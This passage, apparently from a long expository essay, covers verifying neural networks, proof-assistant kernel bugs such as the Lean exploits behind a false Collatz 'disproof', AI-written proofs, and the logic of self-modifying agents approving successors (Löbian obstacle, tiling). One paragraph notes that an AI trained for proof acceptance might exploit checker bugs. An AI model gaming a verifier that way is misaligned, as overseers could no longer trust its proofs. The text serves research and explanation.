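
### Neural networks

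A trained neural network is a fixed calculation that always stops. If its inputs are numbers of limited precision within a limited range, there are finitely many, and a program could in principle try them all. Claims that AI safety is undecidable must therefore involve more than such a network. In practice, trying every input is difficult because it takes so much computation.

Many neural networks are built from linear functions and the function ReLU(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU's input is either positive or not, so a network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ combinations. For each combination the network is linear, and a standard method can determine whether any allowed input gives a bad output. It is therefore decidable whether the network can give a bad output, even when the inputs are real numbers.

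In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is also *NP-complete*, which means that it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. One such puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or not y". A small network can encode it:

1. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
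2. For the clause "x or not y", let s = x + (1 − y) and c = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Then c is s, but never more than 1.
3. For each variable x, let d = x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
4. Output the sum of all the c's minus the sum of all the d's.

If there are m clauses, the output can reach m only when every c is 1 and every d is 0, which means every clause is true and every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output stays below m could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

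Practical verifiers for neural networks start with a version of interval analysis, passing a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Plain intervals lose too much precision because they ignore how values are related. If two parts of a network both compute x, for x between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference, the true answer is always 0, but interval analysis gives [−1, 1]. Better tools keep track of linear relations between values, and split the input range or the cases of a ReLU when the result is too imprecise.

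In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 such tools. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 questions about the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. On two small vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters, the same tool settled only 123 of 200 questions. Another tool, ACT, approved all 200, but almost none of these cases has a known error, so the set is unlikely to reveal a wrong approval. Several tools gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

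Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of single attention layers in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also work one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that trying every input is infeasible because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

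### When the specification is the limit

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what people want from the program. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The converted library passed zlib's test suite too, which is evidence that it does more than leave files unchanged. Later, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a memory error in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the library needs to run but that the proof did not cover.

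Some agents in the Vero tests replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. This was legitimate because the specifications did not cover speed.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote and checked formal specifications for 500 real software problems, then measured how much these helped Claude Opus 4.8 solve them. The model solved 85% of the problems without a formal specification and 95% with a correct one. Its score did not improve when it had to write its own specifications, and only 56% of those passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones left out part of the required behaviour.

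One problem concerned a program that draws a box around a set of points. The correct specification requires every point to be inside the box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could return an enormous box and still pass.

Neither Gödel's theorems nor the halting problem causes these failures. Heiser points out that people's expectations of a system are informal, so no formal proof can show that a specification captures all of them. One can still prove further facts about the specification. For seL4, one such fact is that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, so that one program cannot read another's data without permission.

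It is often unclear how to specify what a neural network should do. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", for example. Many of the competition's questions are instead about whether small changes to a particular image could change the network's answer. A network that gives the same answer for all of those images passes, even if that answer is wrong.

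## Verifying the proof checker

The proofs about seL4 and the Riemann hypothesis are too long for anyone to check by hand. People accept them because a proof assistant accepted them, but a proof assistant is also a program and may have bugs. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* mentions a case in which someone announced that a prover had solved an open problem, but the solution depended on a bug in the prover.

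### A small kernel

Proof assistants usually send every proof through a short checker, called the *kernel*, so that people don't have to trust the rest of the system. In HOL Light, the kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code. HOL Light uses higher-order logic (HOL), which gives every expression a type. The basic types are truth values and "individuals", and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. HOL has ten rules of inference, three axioms and some rules for adding definitions.

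HOL Light stores theorems as a special kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create. One of these functions makes an assumption:

```
assume(p):
    if p is not a statement: fail
    return the theorem "if p, then p"
```

Programs that search for proofs must call these functions. A faulty search program may run for ever or prove the wrong theorem, but it cannot create a theorem that the rules do not allow. Harrison compares this to an operating system, where only the kernel can run in privileged mode. The design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s prover.

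Lean and Rocq instead write out each proof as a long expression, which the kernel checks afterwards. Anyone can export that expression and run a different checker on it.

### Bugs in the logic, the code and the machine

A kernel can accept a false statement for three reasons. Its logic may be inconsistent, its code may not follow the logic, or the software and hardware underneath may not run the code correctly.

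Harrison gives an example of a faulty logic. Early versions of the HOL prover let a definition mention a type that did not appear in the type of the new constant. Let c be the truth value of "any two things of type α are equal", where α can be any type. If α has one member, c is true, and if α is the type of truth values, c is false. Since c does not specify α, it is both true and false.

Isabelle/HOL, a widely used relative of HOL Light, lets people declare a constant first and define it later, with different definitions for different types. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a contradiction that this had allowed. They declared a truth value c without defining it, introduced a type T whose members are "true" and c, and then defined c as "T has two different members". Like the program `contrary`, c then has to differ from itself, because T has only one member if c is true,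 which makes c false, and two if c is false, which makes c true.

Kunčar and Popescu also gave a consistency proof for a corrected system, in which definitions may not overlap and unfolding them must always end. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020) produced the first machine-checked version of the proof and found two fixable mistakes in the original.

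Errors in a kernel's code often involve the names of variables. The statement "there is a y different from x" is true of every number x. Substituting y for x without renaming anything gives "there is a y different from y", which is false, so a correct kernel renames the inner variable first. According to Harrison, almost all the code bugs in HOL provers have been of this sort. In 2015 people found a different kind of bug in Coq's kernel, which accepted a proof of a contradiction because its fast evaluator mixed up the cases of a data type with more than 255 cases. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that Coq had averaged about one critical bug a year.

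Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The other bug was more serious. It affected data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. If the definition also had an unused parameter, part of the definition could bypass the type checker. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited the bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced this to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in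 *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The kernel depends on the language it runs in and on the machine. Harrison knew of one weakness in HOL Light that came from its language, OCaml. At that time OCaml let programs change the letters of an existing string, and HOL Light stored the names of constants as strings. The constant for truth is named "T" and the one for falsehood is named "F", so a program could prove T and then change the "T" to "F", which turned the result into a theorem asserting falsehood.

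Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a similar problem in Lean. The "proof" is a few lines of nonsense, yet Lean 4.33.1 marked it as correct. The error was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to that one. Hardware can also fail, for example when a stray particle flips a bit, but engineers can reliably control such errors.

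### HOL Light in HOL Light

In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. The second incompleteness theorem means that HOL, if consistent, cannot prove Con(HOL). Harrison proved two results close to it:

- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs interpret every type as a set and show that the rules of inference preserve truth. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, we can suppose that there is only one individual. There are two truth values, so there are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those functions to truth values. Every type is then a finite set, and a single infinite set can contain them all. HOL can prove that such a set exists.

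With the axiom of infinity, there are at least as many individuals as whole numbers. The type of functions from individuals to truth values is larger, since it has a member for every set of individuals, and the type of functions from that type to truth values is larger still. HOL cannot prove that any one set is big enough to contain all these types. Harrison adds an axiom that provides such a set, by stating that some infinite size is larger than that of the whole numbers and that whenever a set is below this size, the set of all its subsets is too. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom, but someone who doubted HOL would have no reason to accept a stronger theory.

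The proofs are more useful as evidence about the code. A mistake in renaming variables would normally produce a contradiction whether or not the axiom of infinity was present, so the first result would have exposed it. Harrison wrote that his practical worries had been about the renaming code and that the proof had settled them. His proofs leave out the rules for definitions, and his model ignores some features of OCaml, including mutable strings.

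A bug in HOL Light could have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would appear in exactly this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but quite different code.

### From the logic to a working kernel

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and produced a runnable kernel. They worked in HOL4, another prover with the same logic, and proved two main theorems about that logic.

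The first theorem is that every statement HOL derives is true in every model of its axioms. HOL can prove this about its own rules, because the theorem would hold even if the axioms were contradictory and had no models.

The second is that HOL is consistent, and remains so after any series of definitions that its rules permit. Proving this requires a model of HOL. Kumar and colleagues put the necessary assumption into the theorem itself instead of adding it as an axiom: *if* there is a universe of sets that obeys Zermelo's axioms (an early, weaker form of ZFC) and contains an infinite set, then HOL is consistent. HOL cannot prove the "if" part, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

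For HOL without the axiom of infinity, the condition about an infinite set is unnecessary, and HOL can prove the other conditions. The whole numbers serve as the universe of sets, with the same binary coding that Saitou and Noguchi used in Lean.

Kumar and colleagues then defined each of HOL Light's kernel functions in HOL4 and proved that it returns only theorems that the rules allow. A tool translated these functions into CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical definition, and produced a proof that each translation behaves like the original. The team also found several errors in an earlier formal description of HOL's meaning, written for the prover ProofPower. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) later used the formalisation to study a reflection principle.

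The result still depends on HOL4, which is unverified, though other checkers can check the exported proofs. Kumar and colleagues suggested running the correctness proof through the verified kernel itself. They admitted that this would not be conclusive, since a broken prover might accept an incorrect proof of its own correctness.

Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, extends the result from the kernel to a complete copy of HOL Light. They proved as their main result that every theorem the machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the compiler, so a compiler error can no longer cause a false theorem. People still have to trust HOL4, the mathematical description of the processor, and the assumption about sets if they want to conclude that HOL is consistent.

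### A prover that replaces its own checker

Jared Davis called Milawa "a self-verifying theorem prover" in the title of his 2009 doctoral thesis. Milawa begins with a simple checker that accepts only very detailed proofs. A user can then write a more powerful checker that takes larger steps, and use the old one to prove that any formula the new checker accepts can be proved with the original rules. Milawa then switches to the new checker. Davis repeated this process until the system could use advanced methods such as automatic rewriting.

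An "error" here means accepting a formula that has no proof in the original rules. Milawa does not prove that its formulas are true, or that its logic is consistent, so the second theorem does not apply. The switch still requires some trust, because the old checker establishes only that a proof of φ exists, and Milawa then accepts φ. By Löb's theorem, the logic cannot prove that this step is always safe. It would be unsafe in a theory like T′, the extension of PA that proves "T′ proves 0 = 1" although no such proof exists.

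Magnus Myreen and Davis supplied the missing guarantee from outside Milawa in 2014, when they proved in HOL4 that it prints only true theorems. Their proof covers the logic, the 2,000 lines of Lisp in the kernel and the machine code that runs them. As Kumar and colleagues point out, Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL, so this proof needs no special assumption about sets.

### Rocq and Lean

Rocq and Lean have richer logics than HOL, and their kernels have to compute as well as compare symbols. A statement may contain a program, and the kernel may have to run it to check whether two statements are the same. If the program ran for ever, the check would never finish. *Normalisation* is the property that all such computations end.

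MetaCoq, which Sozeau and colleagues began, has a verified checker for a large part of the language of Coq, now called Rocq. They proved in Coq that any proof the checker accepts follows the rules, and a later version includes a proof that the checker accepts every correct proof. Both results take as an axiom normalisation, the property that every proof computes to a simplest form. If Coq is consistent, it cannot prove this axiom, because normalisation implies consistency. A proof of a contradiction would compute to a simplest form, and the rules allow no proof of a contradiction in that form. Users of the checker therefore still have to trust Coq's logic, though they no longer have to trust the checker's code.

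Lean4Lean is a proof checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean. Mario Carneiro reported in 2024 that it could check all of Lean's mathematical library, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because it is written in Lean, people can use Lean to prove theorems about it, and Carneiro had begun proving that every proof it accepts follows Lean's rules.

This project cannot assume normalisation, because some computations in Lean's logic never end. No program can always decide whether two expressions are equal by Lean's rules, so Lean's kernel fails to accept some valid proofs, which is inconvenient but harmless. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add the assumption that certain very large sets exist, which ZFC cannot prove.

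### What a second kernel adds

Writing another kernel is usually easier than verifying one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel has versions in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Using different languages also protects against errors in a single compiler. The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did not affect nanoda, an independent checker for Lean.

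But nanoda had a different bug, and the notes from Lean (2026) report that Kumar wrote one proof that exploited both bugs. Two kernels give much less protection against deliberate attacks than against accidents. Suppose that each kernel wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, for unrelated reasons. Then only about one in a trillion would get past both by accident. But someone who knows both bugs can write a proof that uses them. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might also find such a proof, because its training rewards acceptance whether or not the proof is valid.

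For proofs that may have been written to deceive, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which checks a proof separately from the program that produced it. This stops attacks that tamper with the kernel's process. The developers say that an exported proof could still exploit some of the kernel bugs they have fixed and pass comparator, unless the user also ran an external checker. None of these precautions would reveal a contradiction in Lean's logic, because every correct kernel implements the same rules.

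### Machine-checked AI proofs in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, far more than referees could read quickly. An unreleased model had written them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean in mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the model that wrote those proofs, because the kernel checks every step.

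The other manuscripts need a human reader or a later formal proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some might contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day it withdrew three, which Retraction Watch attributed to a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi notes that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. Lean's kernel would have caught a sign error.

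A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people meant to state. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who forgets this may state the wrong theorem, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's library already defines the zeta function, so the statement takes only a few lines, however long the proof is.

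In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The kernel's check therefore applies to the Lean theorem, and readers have to check the paper's argument separately.

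The dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills result is about the theorem's statement. The prize problem asks for a proof that a theory used in particle physics exists mathematically and has a property called the mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of existence, and the physicists reviewing it later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, in which a limit exists but few of its properties are proven. Under the official problem description, this does not solve the existence part unless the proof also establishes properties such as the mass gap. Checking the code with more kernels could not settle Woit's objection, because he disputes what the theorem means, not whether its proof is valid.

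## Trust between an agent that acts on proofs and its successor

A kernel checks each proof before accepting it. A machine that builds another machine has a harder task, because it must decide in advance whether to rely on proofs that its successor has not found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) formulated this as a mathematical problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A *tiling* agent would approve a successor of nearly the same design, which would approve another, so that the design repeats like the tiles on a floor. An agent that rewrites its own code is a special case, since the rewritten agent is its successor.

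### The Löbian obstacle

The agent in the model has a goal G and a formal theory T that describes its surroundings. It performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G. If b is the sentence "the agent performs this action", the agent needs a proof in T of b → G.

Suppose the agent is considering whether to build a successor with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. It has to prove that building the successor achieves G, and the obvious argument goes like this:

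1. The successor will perform some action b.
2. By its rule, it will have found a T-proof of b → G. In symbols, □(b → G).
3. Therefore b → G is true.
4. Since the successor performs b, the goal is achieved.

The parent can establish the second step by reading the successor's code. The third step needs an instance of the reflection principle, □(b → G) → (b → G), and by Löb's theorem T proves this only if it already proves b → G. Because of this difficulty, called the *Löbian obstacle*, the parent would have to prove that every action the successor might perform would achieve the goal. It cannot do that if some of those actions are bad, and if it could, it would have little need for a successor.

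The obstacle also appears in less demanding designs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests a different action and supplies a proof that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent performs the suggested action if the proof passes a check, and otherwise performs the fallback. To approve such a successor by the argument above, T would already have to prove that the successor's fallback is the worst of its available actions.

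In this model, an agent that leaves its code alone is also choosing a successor, because tomorrow's agent will act on proofs that today's agent has not seen. This is a problem for the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Such a machine cannot prove that a new version with the same theory is reliable. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it also has difficulty evaluating the option of not rewriting. It cannot prove that its present theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, the machine would accept any proof, including a faulty proof for the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

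Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the obstacle as a problem within a simplified model, and do not predict that it will stop real AI systems from modifying themselves. Löb's theorem only restricts what T can prove about T-proofs. A stronger theory can prove that T is sound, and T itself can often prove that a particular successor has a particular property, just as people proved facts about seL4. Later writers sometimes read the obstacle more strongly, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is too broad when it states that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor.

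The same difficulty arises for agents that don't search for formal proofs. Standard logics of knowledge include the principle "if the agent knows φ, then φ", and standard logics of belief include "the agent does not believe a contradiction". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that both kinds of logic become inconsistent once their language contains self-referential sentences. Their other axioms are the derivability conditions with "knows" or "believes" in place of "proves", so Löb's theorem applies. A logic of belief, for example, proves "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and therefore proves 0 = 1. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies tiling for agents that maximise expected utility instead of acting on proofs.

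### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can complete the third step for a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another rewrite by this argument.

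Starting with a stronger theory does not remove the limit. The sequence of theories continues through the infinite ordinals, and an agent that uses T_ω can choose a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, so it need not fix the number of rewrites at the start. But every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the rewrites still end. It is also odd that, in a theory of self-improvement, each generation must use a theory that proves less than its parent's.

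### The procrastination paradox

Giving T an axiom that whatever T proves is true doesn't safely remove the obstacle, because T would then be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. A story that Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox* shows more directly what goes wrong.

Suppose the agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is. It reasons as follows:

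- If I do not press the button now, I will be in the same position at the next step.
- I will then either press it or have a proof that the button gets pressed even if I wait.
- Whatever I prove is true, so the button gets pressed in either case.
- It is therefore fine to wait.

The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares note that the argument hardly depends on how the agent works. It only requires the agent to have enough trust in its later self's conclusions.

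This failure is the opposite of the Löbian obstacle. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot prove that its later self's proofs are reliable, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button at once. Here the obstacle gives the right result, and Fallenstein and Soares describe this as ZFC's solution to the paradox. Any method that lets an agent approve its successors must therefore also ensure that the agents do not all leave the work to the next one.

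### Chains of theories that never end

The sequence T₇, T₆, T₅ and so on ends because each theory is built up from the one below. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a sequence of theories that goes on for ever, in which every theory proves the reflection principle for the next. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n is not the number of a ZF-proof of a contradiction". The theory Tₙ now consists of PA and, for every formula, the axiom

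if ψ(n), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

The diagonal lemma allows these definitions to refer to one another. If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can check any particular case by calculation. So T₀ proves reflection for T₁, T₁ proves it for T₂, and so on, which lets an agent approve successors indefinitely. Every theory in the chain is at least as strong as PA.

The chain is consistent if ZF is. Suppose first that ZF were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number of a ZF-proof of a contradiction. PA refutes ψ(n), so the extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect, and Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Then Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus reflection for PA, and after finitely many such steps we reach T₀. ZF can prove that every theory built this way is consistent, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could confirm this by calculation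 and would then prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZF cannot do. The other theories are consistent too, because each one proves the consistency of the next. If the next were inconsistent, the theory before it could confirm this by a finite calculation and would be inconsistent as well.

Unfortunately, every theory Tₙ in the chain also proves Z, the statement that ZF is inconsistent. Let P be the statement "for every n, Tₙ proves Z".

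1. Suppose that PA proves P. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves P, and in particular proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves Z.
2. If ψ(n) is true, reflection for Tₙ₊₁ gives Z. If ψ(n) is false, then n is the number of a ZF-proof of a contradiction, and Z follows immediately. Tₙ can carry out this argument, so Tₙ proves Z.
3. PA can formalise the first two steps, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
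4. PA therefore does prove P, and the first two steps show that every Tₙ proves Z.

This is the procrastination paradox again, with finding a contradiction in ZF in place of pressing the button. T₀ proves that the 215-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction will eventually halt. An agent that used T₀ and had to wait for the machine to halt would wait forever, despite having a proof that the wait would end.

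In December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano repaired the chain by weakening its axioms. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines Tₙ as PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". All the theories are consistent by the same argument as before. Each added axiom is therefore true, so the theories are also sound.

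However, each theory can rely on the next only for some kinds of goal. Consistency gives reflection for sentences of the form "every number passes test P". This covers a goal such as "the world is never destroyed", provided that a program can check whether the world still exists at a given time, but not a goal such as "the button eventually gets pressed".

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare rewards. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that later rewards count for less, so that the total is always finite. The claim "action a earns at least as much as the fallback" compares two infinite sums. It is equivalent to the claim that, for all times m and n, what a earns up to time m plus the most it could still earn afterwards is at least what the fallback earns up to time n. Each case is a finite calculation if the rewards and weights are computable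 fractions, so the claim has the required form.

In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) describe how far such chains can go in general. They trace the method behind the unsound chain to the logician Albert Visser. The next table uses the results they report to show, for different kinds of goal, whether there is an endless chain in which every theory is reliable about such goals and proves that the next theory is too. It assumes that a program can list the theories in the chain and can check whether a goal's condition holds at any particular time.

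| Form of the goal | Example | Is there such a chain? |
|---|---|---|
| never | the file is never overwritten | yes |
| eventually | the button gets pressed | yes |
| every time, eventually | every request gets an answer | yes |
| from some time on, always | the system stops crashing for good | no |

The positive answer for "eventually" may be surprising after the paradox. If an agent leaves the button alone in a chain that is reliable about such goals, it has proved that someone will press the button, and that theorem is true. So some later agent must run out of time before it finds the proof it needs to leave the button alone, and press it.

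In each of these chains, PA can prove for any particular theory that it proves the consistency of the next one. But PA cannot prove this for all the theories at once, or else T₀ would be inconsistent. In Fallenstein's chain, a general proof would need ψ(n) for every n, which is the consistency of ZF. An agent can approve its own successor, but it cannot prove by this route that all later agents will be able to approve theirs.

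### Safe for κ steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present another of Fallenstein's ideas, called *parametric polymorphism*, in which every generation uses the same theory. The theory T_κ is PA with a new symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For each formula φ it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

This is the reflection principle, except that a proof that something is true of κ guarantees only that it is true of κ − 1.

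The agent acts only if T_κ proves that everything will stay safe for κ steps after the action. Suppose it considers building a successor that has the same rule and will act one step later. The successor will act only if T_κ proves that everything will then stay safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the parent can conclude that everything will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor acts. If the parent also proves that the present step is safe, this makes up for the step lost in the axiom and gives a total of κ steps, as its own rule requires. (If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove.)

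To show that T_κ is sound, we prove by induction that all its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because they begin with "if κ > 0". Now suppose that all theorems of T_κ are true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. The new axioms state that if T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n), which follows from our supposition. All the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, are then true when κ is n + 1.

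The soundness proof takes place outside T_κ. With φ taken to be 0 = 1, T_κ can prove "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent", but it cannot prove κ > 0, since that is false when κ is 0. So people who know the soundness proof can learn more from the agent's theorems than the agent can. If the agent proves that everything stays safe for κ steps, they can replace κ with a million and conclude that everything stays safe for a million steps. The agent cannot prove from the same theorem that even the next step is safe.

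The method also avoids procrastination, because a theorem of T_κ must be true when κ is 0. Suppose the goal is for someone to press the button within κ steps, where 0 steps means now. An agent that waits would fail when κ is 0, so T_κ cannot prove that waiting is acceptable. For the same reason, the agent cannot hand over a job that only its successor could do. Parametric polymorphism suits goals about keeping things safe, but is much less useful for goals that take several agents to reach.

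### Reflection from large cardinals

Self-replacing software has a similar problem. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with a new version if someone supplies a proof that the new version is safe. Verifying the original system requires showing that whatever its proof checker accepts is true. By Löb's theorem, the checker's own logic cannot prove this in general.

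In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar built tools in the prover HOL4 that derive the missing principle from a stronger assumption. For almost any statement φ, the tools produce a theorem that if HOL proves φ, then φ holds. They start from the earlier result that everything HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms, then construct a particular model in which φ means the same as it does outside the model. If HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model and hence true.

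The construction of the model assumes that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists.

This principle works only once. A proof inside HOL may use the ordinary axioms but not the large cardinal that justified the reflection, so the next version of the operating system could not repeat the argument. With two such cardinals, one larger than the other, we can rely on proofs that assume one. In general, with n + 1 of them, we can rely on proofs that assume n.

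Fallenstein and Kumar use a counter to extend this to any number of updates. The system accepts a new version v only with a proof of this statement:

for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v and its later versions behave safely for t updates.

To show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, we need every version it might accept to be safe for t updates. The required proof establishes this if we assume one more cardinal than the proof does. The number of cardinals goes up by one as the number of remaining updates goes down by one, so each new version can reuse the argument. The counting works the same way in T_κ.

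At the top, people still have to assume that for every t there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The existence of a single *Mahlo cardinal*, a larger kind of cardinal, would guarantee this. Set theorists often work with this assumption.

### Assertible instead of true

The mathematician Nik Weaver tried changing what the agent needs to conclude. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a machine that builds an assistant solely to find proofs. The assistant uses the same theory T as the machine and reports that it has proved A. The machine can prove that T proves A, but to act on A it would have to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

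Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine act on "T proves A" wherever it may act on A. The machine might prove "either A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either half, and then it still could not act.

Weaver instead adds a predicate "is assertible" to the language, meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include these:

- If A, then A is assertible.
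- If A → B and A are both assertible, then so is B.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then so is "for every n, A(n)".

The logic deliberately omits the axiom "if A is assertible, then A", because that axiom would bring back Löb's theorem. It also does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. If we add an axiom that all the main axioms are assertible, the system proves that every one of its theorems is assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The machine may then act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A. This handles both the assistant's report and the either-or case.

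In this sense the system verifies its own soundness, but "assertible" is weaker than "true". Weaver proves that if the arithmetic the system starts from is sound, it never proves a false arithmetical sentence to be assertible. If it starts from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, and the machine may do anything it has a rule for. So the guarantee again depends on trusting the starting theory from outside the system.

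A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because the parent has to endorse all its future decisions at once. Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 greater than the next. The first agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"), the second agent κ₂ times, and so on. No whole numbers can satisfy all the conditions on these constants, since they would have to decrease for ever. But any finite number of the conditions can hold together, so they do not produce a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem as it stands has a more standard solution.

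### Finite machines

The chains and paradoxes above involve endless sequences of agents and proofs of any length, whereas a real machine can read only a limited number of symbols before it has to act. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox hard to take seriously because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems that are unlikely to arise.

Let □ₙφ mean "φ has a T-proof of at most n symbols". For any fixed n, T proves □ₙφ → φ with a proof that checks every string of up to n symbols, much as PA proves explicit reflection. Löb's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to a successor with a fixed limit on the length of its proofs. But checking every string is infeasible in practice, so the parent would want a much shorter general argument.

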